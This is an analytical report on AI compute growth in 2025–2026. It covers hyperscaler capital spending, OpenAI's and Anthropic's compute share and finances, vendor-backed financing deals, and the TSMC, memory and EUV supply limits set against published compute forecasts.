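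Computing power can also grow without a matching increase in capital spending, as when Oracle's customers supply their own chips or when a cloud company leases a building that an outside owner paid for. The more the companies rely on such arrangements to protect their cash, the less accurately their capital spending reflects how many chips the industry is buying.

Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated the budgets. In January, analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for 2026, and by July they expected about $730 billion, 50% more, according to figures Reuters compiled. The companies kept raising their own plans: Amazon's from $200 billion to $220 billion, the bottom of Meta's range from $115 billion to $135 billion, and Alphabet's from $175–185 billion to about $195–205 billion.

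If spending in 2027 beat UBS's forecast by the same 50%, it would grow 88% instead of 25%, and the crossover would not come that year. FactSet says the expected peak in spending growth keeps moving later as developers release larger models and agents need more computing power.

There are a few signs in the other direction. Alibaba has said that it may reduce its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, according to 文. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less in the third quarter than analysts had expected. It now plans to spend about $170 billion for the full year, down from an earlier forecast of $175 billion, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. The cut is small, but Microsoft made it while its free cash flow was still positive, and the other four companies already depend on outside money to raise their budgets further.

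## OpenAI and Anthropic's growing share of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so their computing power can grow faster than the industry's total if they rent chips that someone else was using before.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the site at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal left SpaceX's own AI developer, SpaceXAI, with less compute and did not add to the world's total.

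### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years.

The conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of servers and other equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast. One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100-equivalents of Hopper chips or 1,210 of GB200s. OpenAI added 1,300 MW in 2025, so it would have ended the year with about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the new chips were Hoppers and almost 2 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate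 lies in between because Nvidia was selling both.

The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It accounts for uncertainty in the chip mix, rounding in OpenAI's figures, a delay of up to about two quarters between sale and installation, and a 10% chance that the gigawatts include cooling and other overheads.

A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, gives a similar total for the end of 2025 (1.64 million) but a higher one for the end of 2024 (506,000 instead of 384,000). By this estimate, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 instead of 4.5-fold. The world's stock roughly tripled that year, so OpenAI's share rose by half according to the power figures but hardly at all according to the spending figures. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because they come directly from OpenAI and describe a single date.

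If the power figures are right, about three quarters of OpenAI's compute growth in 2025 came from renting more capacity, and the rest came from better performance per watt.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a rival's guess. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, but Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

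In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Its later estimates add up to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which is 18% of the total if chips take one quarter to install and 24% if they take two.

### How long the share can keep rising

Epoch AI illustrates the limit with an example that starts from a 20% share of the world's compute. If the compute behind that share grows 4× a year while the world's total grows 3×, the share doubles in 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3)) and reaches 80% in 4.8 years.

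The world's stock has since grown more slowly, at about 2.6× a year. If the two companies still managed 4×, their share would rise by 54% a year and the limit would arrive much sooner:

| Share reached, starting from 20% | World grows 3× a year | World grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 100% | 5.6 years | 3.7 years |

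The lower rows are unrealistic. Much of the world's compute is committed under long contracts, and Google and Meta, which own about a third of it, need much of their share for advertising, recommendations and their own models. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) already add up to 38% of the world's operating compute, or 51% assuming the longer installation delay. If all five grew their compute a third faster than the world total, their combined share would reach 80% in about 1.5 to 2.5 years.

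Once a developer's share of the world's compute stops rising, its compute can keep growing 4× a year only if the world's total does too. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, total spending on chips would have to grow about 2.7× a year (4 ÷ 1.49). At the 1.3× that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers, it would have to grow 3.1×. Spending would have to grow faster in the first year, because quadrupling a stock that has been tripling each year takes 4.5 times the previous year's additions. Even with the 1.49× improvement, spending would have to triple that year.

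Epoch AI supposes total AI capital expenditure might be $1 trillion in 2027. If it then grew 2.7× a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of today's US GDP.

More likely, the developers will slow to the industry's pace, which would make better chips a larger part of their growth. A developer whose compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 2.6× gets about 31% of its growth from a rising share of the world's compute. If the rest divides as it does for the industry, higher spending supplies about 39% of the developer's growth and better hardware 30%. Without the rising share, hardware's part would rise to the industry's figure of about 44%, even with chips improving at the same rate.

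### Spending in the second half of 2026

The two companies were still expanding faster than the industry in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending was growing about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

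Spending can grow faster than compute when capacity is scarce, and there are signs that this has happened. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which its share prospectus describes as costing "significantly more" than multi-year contracts. These commitments made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

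Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. In August 2025, Epoch AI's source for market prices listed a GB200 at $3.30 an hour. The contracts may differ in length and in what they include, but a gap this wide suggests that a developer in a hurry gets much less compute per dollar than chip prices alone would imply.

Developers pay such prices because demand for tokens is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing roughly 10× a year and supply 3.4×. The demand estimate relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes.

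EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. If the company's compute spending kept growing 4× a year, it would total about $100 billion over those months, so existing contracts cover roughly 70% of that amount.

They don't cover much growth after that. The prospectus projects $451.6 billion of these costs before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic would have to sign far larger contracts to stay on a 4× trend, because the second year alone would cost about $400 billion.

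### How much revenue covers

Anthropic spent more on compute in 2025 than it earned in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $6.8 billion on compute, including $4.1 billion for research and development, and earned $4.5 billion in revenue. Investors had to cover the difference, along with salaries and other expenses.

Revenue then grew much faster than costs:

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
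|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 151% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $9.8 billion | 58% |

The second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the third-quarter share comes from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but this included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

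So Anthropic's customers now pay for its current compute, and investors' money is mostly a reserve for future commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its initial public offering in November then raised $81 billion, the most in any company's initial offering. Two days before trading began, Anthropic had proposed an offering worth $58 billion to $64 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so investors were willing to provide considerably more.

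*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. That alone would pay for about 1.5 times the next year of compute on the 4× trend, but even with the offering added, it would not cover the year after. Continued growth therefore depends on revenue. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, a rate equivalent to 4.7× over a full year, while compute costs rose about 75%. In the quarter before, revenue had risen 144%.

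OpenAI depends much more on investors. In *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) relays press reports that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below plan. The company also had a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion. Revenue of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, so revenue covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's quarterly operating costs of about $26 billion.

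If OpenAI tripled its compute spending again, it would need $150 billion in 2027. If its revenue stayed flat, it would fall $100 billion short on compute alone, more than Anthropic raised in its record offering. Landymore also cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering its target.

Two months of flat revenue is a short period, and OpenAI expects advertising and cybersecurity products to drive future growth. As recently as August, You and Bye found that the two companies' combined annualized revenue had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. The total combines two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

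If OpenAI ran short of money while computing power was scarce, chip purchases would not necessarily fall, because Anthropic or others could rent what OpenAI gave up. But chip sales do depend partly on OpenAI. Nvidia has disclosed that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed to a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers.

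### Sellers who finance their customers

AI companies can rent computing power out of revenue, but another company must first buy the hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, the company had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to start. At $38 billion per GW, the 1.4 GW that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $53 billion to build, or more than four years of compute bills at its early-2026 rate.

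Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the chips or the computing power. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic must pay for the capacity they deliver even if it goes unused.

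Sellers can also guarantee a customer's debts instead of lending the money themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than 1 GW of TPU systems this way:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, and to buy the systems as they arrived.
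3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Google plays a similar role in the data centers for these systems. Developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss.

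Epoch AI sees these deals as a sensible way to share risk. Lenders know little about how Anthropic would perform in a downturn, but they can judge Broadcom by its long record, and Broadcom profits when more TPUs enter service. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. On $24 billion, that difference is worth up to $660 million a year, although part of it reflects the order in which lenders are repaid. Some investors were willing to lend without a guarantee, relying only on Anthropic's payments and the hardware.

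The less favorable reading is that sellers are helping to create the demand they report. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents from Amazon, part of Amazon's cloud revenue may be its own money coming back. The seller's accounts also improve when the valuation of the company it invested in rises. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) cites a $12.3 billion increase that Amazon reported in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. The underlying weakness, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), is that Anthropic has fixed obligations while its customers can leave at any time.

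Sellers' money is probably not the main source of Anthropic's demand today. Forlini reports that Amazon may provide $15 billion of infrastructure financing. Together with its first $8 billion, that is about a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon. Anthropic's revenue also now exceeds its compute costs, so it could pay its current compute bills without new investment. The idea that sellers are funding their own sales fits 2025 better, when Anthropic's compute cost 1.5 times its revenue.

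Future demand is less certain than the totals imply. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that either side may be able to end or that depend on a supplier first obtaining financing, buildings or approvals. SpaceX and Anthropic can each cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice.

The guarantees also tend to fail together. If demand for AI fell and Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose a major customer and owe its lenders money just as used TPUs became harder to sell. Broadcom can probably absorb $29 billion. But it and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take up to $690 billion of debt. Guaranteeing the same proportion would put about $600 billion at risk, roughly nine times Broadcom's current annual revenue from AI chips.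 Later deals will need other guarantors or lenders who accept more of the risk. Without either, developers will have to buy computing power more slowly, even if chips improve quickly.

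## TSMC, memory makers and the building of new chip factories

The people who finance data centers assume that someone can make the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, produces more than 90% of the advanced processors in AI servers, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. If its customers raise their budgets by 50%, TSMC can't make 50% more chips that year. Some of the extra money pays for factories that open years later, and some of it only raises prices.

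### How long each step takes to expand

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which TSMC patterns the circuits of many processor dies. TSMC's most advanced generations of manufacturing processes, called nodes, are N5, N3 and N2 (5, 3 and 2 nanometers). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this packaging too, using a method called CoWoS.

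The scarcest input limits how many accelerators the industry can make. If it has enough dies for 10 million, memory for 8 million and packaging for 7 million, it can make 7 million.

Wafer production is the slowest to expand. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's spending in 2026 therefore adds almost no capacity that year and a little in 2027. Most of the capacity it pays for arrives in 2028 and 2029. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new node, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years.

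Packaging can grow faster. TSMC's packaging capacity reportedly grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, as did HBM production (Dean, 2025, *Compute Forecast*). Even so, Wei said in July 2026 that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Accelerators are also getting larger. TSMC now makes packages five times the size of the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and it is developing versions nine and 14 times that size. Larger packages use more capacity per accelerator, so doubling capacity doesn't double the number of finished accelerators.

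New memory plants also take years to build. Samsung and SK Hynix expect shortages to last for years despite rising investment, partly because manufacturing has become more complex, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026). SK Hynix has moved up its schedule by 12 years for a group of factories in Yongin, South Korea. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend about $710 billion at three Korean sites over the coming decades and doesn't expect even the faster schedule to meet demand.

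These delays mean that chip supply in 2026 reflects decisions TSMC made when AI budgets were much smaller:

| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Change | When most of the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $30.45 billion | | 2025–2026 |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% | 2026–2027 |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% | 2027–2028 |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion | About +52% | 2028–2029 |
| 2027, analysts' forecasts | $75–90 billion | +21% to +45% | 2029–2030 |

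The last column applies Wei's two to three years to every row. TSMC's spending was flat in 2024, when buyers tripled their spending on AI chips.

TSMC has not said how much it will spend in 2027. In October 2026 it kept its 2026 budget unchanged and said it was too early to discuss later years, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also gives analysts' forecasts for 2027: $75 billion on average, $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. TSMC did say that it would spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

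Even these figures overstate the growth in capacity, because each new node needs more expensive equipment. TSMC says N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14, the node after N2, will cost even more.

TSMC's revenue also appears to have grown faster than its wafer output. Revenue rose 35.9% in 2025, but an analyst on the January call estimated that the average wafer price rose about 20%. If so, TSMC shipped only about 13% more wafers (1.359 ÷ 1.2). Part of the price increase reflects a shift towards advanced wafers, which give customers more transistors per wafer.

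### Growth that can happen only once

AI chip production has grown much faster than TSMC's total output because AI started with a tiny share of that output. Dean estimates that accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023, when some of those lines reportedly ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Filling idle lines and taking over wafers that would have gone into phones are much quicker than building a factory.

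TSMC increases its output by converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, sharing work among its N7, N5 and N3 lines, and getting more wafers out of existing factories. It described such productivity gains as its main source of additional supply for 2026 and 2027.

AI's share of the most advanced wafers can be estimated from TSMC's results for 2025:

1. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue, which leaves about 90% for wafers.
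2. N5 and N3 brought in 60% of wafer revenue, or about 54% of all revenue.
3. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of all revenue, or roughly 18%.

If all of the accelerator revenue came from N5 and N3 wafers, AI's share of those wafers was about a third. If the accelerator revenue instead included all the advanced packaging revenue, only 8 of the 18 percentage points came from wafers, and AI's share was about 15%. The true figure is probably in between, and both estimates are far above 3%.

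How long the share can keep rising depends on how fast AI chip production grows and how quickly TSMC expands its advanced lines. Suppose AI chip production grows 1.65× a year, the rate that Dean forecast, and that AI can take at most 80% of the wafers, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need some as well:

| AI's share in 2025 | Years to reach 80% if advanced output grows 15% a year | Years to reach 80% if it grows 25% a year |
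|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 33% | 2.5 | 3.2 |

In most of these cases, the easy growth ends between late 2027 and 2030. After that, AI chip output could grow only as fast as TSMC and its rivals expand their advanced production lines.

AI and related products already account for most of TSMC's revenue growth. High-performance computing, which includes accelerators, server processors and networking chips, rose from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026. It contributed about 87% of the increase in revenue between the average quarter of 2025 and that quarter. Smartphone revenue also rose slightly, but if wafer prices kept climbing at the 2025 rate, phone makers probably received fewer wafers.

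Accelerators also compete with other AI hardware for wafers. Agents need many ordinary processors (CPUs) to run programs and handle data, and the newest CPUs use the same nodes as accelerators. Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers between the two.

TSMC's forecast for AI revenue depends on AI making up a growing share of its total revenue. In October 2025 it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by 40-odd percent a year, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. In January it raised this to a mid-to-high-fifties percentage for 2024 to 2029, compared with about 25% for the whole company. At annual growth rates of 57% and 25%, AI's share of TSMC's revenue would reach roughly 45% by 2029, and the increase in share would account for about half of AI's growth. In July, Wei said that AI growth would be stronger than the January forecast but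 gave no new number.

### The AI 2027 forecast and actual supply

Dean's *Compute Forecast* was written for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. It uses the area division, which measures silicon area instead of dollars. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip production would grow 1.65× a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.35×, so more chips would account for 63% of the growth and better chips for 37%.

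The estimate of about 1.65× growth came from packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to be the scarcest parts. Production capacity for each would double every year, but more difficult manufacturing would offset part of the gain. Dean did not expect wafers to be a limit before 2028, and calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use only about 40% of N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. Four doublings from a 3% share actually give 48%, though new factories would lower that figure.

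Supply has grown faster than Dean expected:

| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Produced in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Produced in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Produced in 2026 | 25 million | About 33 million at the current trend |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million at the current trend |

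The 2024 figure is the sum of the quarterly sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026. It is slightly too high because Epoch AI later cut its estimate for Amazon's chips. The 2026 figures are based on additions growing 2.5× over the year. If they do, 2026 production will exceed the forecast by about 30%.

Dean's forecast was close on the amount of silicon but too low on performance. It predicted that in 2025 chip area would grow 1.64× and performance per area 1.36×. Nvidia and Google shipped about 1.76 times as many dies in the first nine months of 2025 as a year earlier, and each die was on average about 1.76 times as fast. The number of dies only roughly measures chip area, because die sizes differ.

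Much of that jump in performance can't be repeated. A Blackwell die is only about 26% faster than an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the rest came from dropping weak chips, such as Nvidia's restricted H20 and Google's small TPU v5e, which used silicon but did little computing and so pulled down the average in 2024.

Dean expected wafer supply to limit chip production after 2027, cutting its growth from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. If performance per area kept growing 1.35× a year, total growth would fall to 1.69× and better chips would contribute 57% of it. They would become the larger contributor because production had slowed, with chip design improving no faster than before.

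TSMC's spending since then makes a drop to 1.25× in 2028 less likely. Its 2026 budget is twice what it spent in 2024, and most of the resulting capacity arrives in 2028 and 2029. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the October call, TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. It plans to start mass production at new N3 factories in Tainan (first half of 2027 and first half of 2028), Arizona (third quarter of 2027) and Japan (2028).

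TSMC's revenue forecast is compatible with a wide range of growth in AI chip production. If AI revenue grows 57% a year and wafer prices stay flat, production also grows 1.57× a year. If wafer prices rise 20% a year, as they recently did, production grows only 1.31× a year, slightly below Dean's 1.35× for chip efficiency. Whether more chips or better chips contribute more to compute growth in 2028 and 2029 could therefore depend on how much of TSMC's revenue growth comes from higher prices.

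### Why TSMC builds cautiously

TSMC is cautious about building factories because a half-empty one is costly, not because it lacks money. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities in September 2026, twice its capital budget for the year, and was still raising its dividend.

A factory that costs $20 billion and loses its value evenly over five years costs $4 billion a year whether it runs or not. In an example with invented sales figures, it sells $10 billion of wafers a year at full capacity, pays $2 billion for materials and other costs that rise with output, and makes a profit of $4 billion. If orders then fall by 25%, the profit halves to $2 billion, and at half capacity the factory only breaks even.

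TSMC also has to invest before it knows what demand will be. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that a careless investment of this size would be "a big disaster". He questioned the large cloud companies about their returns and checked their finances. In July he said he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but couldn't rule out a dip before then.

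TSMC assumes that demand will be lower than its customers' combined orders. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI developers each plan to win half the market, their chip orders add up to 150% of it. TSMC also sends its own staff to check progress and power supply at US data centers, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

Other companies get most of the reward when TSMC makes more AI chips. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, while TSMC's revenue from accelerators was around $22 billion, or 11% of that. Nvidia's net profit in the nine months to October 2025 was about $77 billion, almost twice TSMC's capital spending for the whole year. Nvidia loses more sales than TSMC does if TSMC builds too little, but TSMC has to pay for any factory that sits empty.

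Nvidia and its customers could change this by sharing the risk, either by paying in advance or by promising to buy a minimum number of wafers for many years. Memory customers have begun to do something similar. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Such guarantees only work if the buyer can still pay in a downturn, and cloud companies that already depend on borrowing are less convincing guarantors than they were in 2024.

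A long shortage is also a risk for TSMC because it gives customers a reason to help its competitors. Samsung and Intel want more of this work, and Elon Musk's Terafab project would add a new manufacturer. So far TSMC is in a strong position. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October. TSMC was discussing whether to use Terafab's capacity, on condition that it ran the factory. TSMC's Wei estimates that designing a chip for another manufacturer's process and reaching high volume takes about five years, so competitors are unlikely to relieve the shortage much before 2030.

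The evidence suggests that TSMC responds to demand with a delay. In July it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, which Morningstar read as a response to cloud companies raising their 2027 budgets. This delay makes a sudden fall in AI spending especially costly. If cloud budgets level off in 2028, as many forecasters expect, the factories TSMC is paying for now will open just as demand stops growing.

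### EUV machines and the Europe 2031 forecast

More factories also need more extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which pattern the finest layers of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sold 44 in 2024. In July, TSMC said it saw no bottleneck for its own plans because it orders well ahead, but in October it described equipment supply as tight. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028.

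Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, attributes a coming slowdown in AI compute growth mainly to these machines. It projects that growth will fall from 3.4× a year in the past to about 2.2× in 2026 and 1.25× by 2031. The world's AI data centers would still grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to roughly 370 GW in 2031. The AI Futures Project had earlier projected 435 GW by 2030.

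Europe 2031 checks this against the number of EUV machines. It assumes there will be about 700 by 2031, based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. In theory, these machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, they could supply 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast.

The result can be tested with one further assumption, that 300 machines were running at the start of 2026 and that the number rises steadily to 700 by the end of 2031:

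1. The average is 500 machines over six years, or 3,000 machine-years.
2. Dividing 780 to 870 GW by 3,000 gives 0.26 to 0.29 GW per machine per year, so chips for one gigawatt a year take about three and a half to four machines.
3. Growing from 30 to 370 GW requires 340 GW of new chips, or 39% to 44% of what the machines could make.
4. If chips for another 66 GW have to replace worn-out ones, the share rises to between 47% and 52%.

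The arithmetic works, but only barely once replacement is included. The machines could make enough chips for about twice 370 GW of AI if none of their capacity went to phones, PCs and other products, so the forecast depends on an assumption about how much capacity AI can take from other buyers.

The growth rates are less clear, because Europe 2031 states its totals in gigawatts, while its rates resemble earlier estimates in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. If electrical power grew 2.2× in 2026, the industry would have to add 36 GW of chips, which would take about 39% of estimated EUV capacity. That looks too high, because AI probably used between 15% and a third of TSMC's N5 and N3 wafers in 2025. If 2.2× describes computing power and performance per watt improves 1.4×, electrical power grows only about 1.6×, which takes 17 GW of new chips and 19% of EUV capacity. AI would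 then need an average of about 44% of EUV capacity over the following five years.

On the second reading, the number of chips can keep growing quickly for several years as AI's share of EUV capacity more than doubles. Once that share stops rising, growth depends on the number of machines, which increases by about 15% a year in this example, and on getting more out of each one.

ASML can't quickly change this. Going from 300 to 700 machines already requires an average of 67 new ones a year, 50% more than it sold in 2024. If ASML made another 100 over the six years, bringing the total to 800, the number of machine-years would rise only 10%, because many of the additional machines would arrive late in that period.

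If growth in electrical power slowed to 1.25× a year while performance per watt kept improving 1.4× a year, computing power would grow 1.75× a year, and better hardware would account for 60% of that growth. As in Dean's forecast for the years after 2027, better chips would contribute more than additional chips because factories couldn't produce enough chips.

### When higher spending raises prices

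While factories are full, buyers who raise their budgets mostly compete for the same parts. Memory is the clearest example. Wei told investors in July that he envied memory makers their 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. At that margin, memory that costs $14 to make sells for $100, compared with $28 at a 50% margin.

SK Hynix had revenue of $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). TSMC, which makes nearly all the processors that use this memory, had revenue of $46.7 billion. TSMC has raised its prices much less than SK Hynix has. Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers couldn't survive it.

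A simple example shows how much of a larger budget such price rises can absorb. Suppose memory makes up $20 of every $100 that a buyer spends on AI hardware, everything else stays the same price, and the buyer's budget rises by 50%:

| Price of memory | Cost of the same hardware | Growth in hardware bought | Fall in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $100 | 1.50× | None |
| Doubles | $120 | 1.25× | 17% |
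| Triples | $140 | 1.07× | 29% |

If the price of memory triples, almost all of the extra money goes to memory makers, and performance per dollar falls even though the chips are the same.

Higher prices eventually lead to more supply because they pay for new plants. Castellano (2026) reports in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that Samsung is investing $34 billion in HBM, and warns that the danger of a glut may come when the new factories start production. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory stocks had stalled because investors feared a glut.

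SK Hynix disagrees and expects the shortage to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). A memory maker benefits from predicting a long shortage while it negotiates prices, but SK Hynix's long-term agreements are better evidence because they commit customers. The agreements leave up to half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 exposed to a fall in demand. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, also describes a risk of overcapacity after the current shortages, which have spread to other industries.

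A memory glut would reverse the effect on performance per dollar. In the example, if memory fell from three times its old price back to the original level, the same budget would buy 40% more hardware. That is almost as much as a typical year's gain in performance per dollar, and it would not require better chips. If prices fell in 2028, when many forecasters expect budgets to grow more slowly, growth in computing power would slow less.

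## Nvidia, Google and the research that makes chips faster

A fall in memory prices would raise performance per dollar only once. If spending keeps growing 1.68× a year, performance per dollar would have to grow faster than 1.68× a year, up from 1.49×, for hardware to contribute more to compute growth than spending does. On a logarithmic scale, that is 30% more progress each year. Some of the recent gains came from research that can keep producing them, while others came from steps engineers can take only a few times.

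### What made Blackwell and Rubin faster

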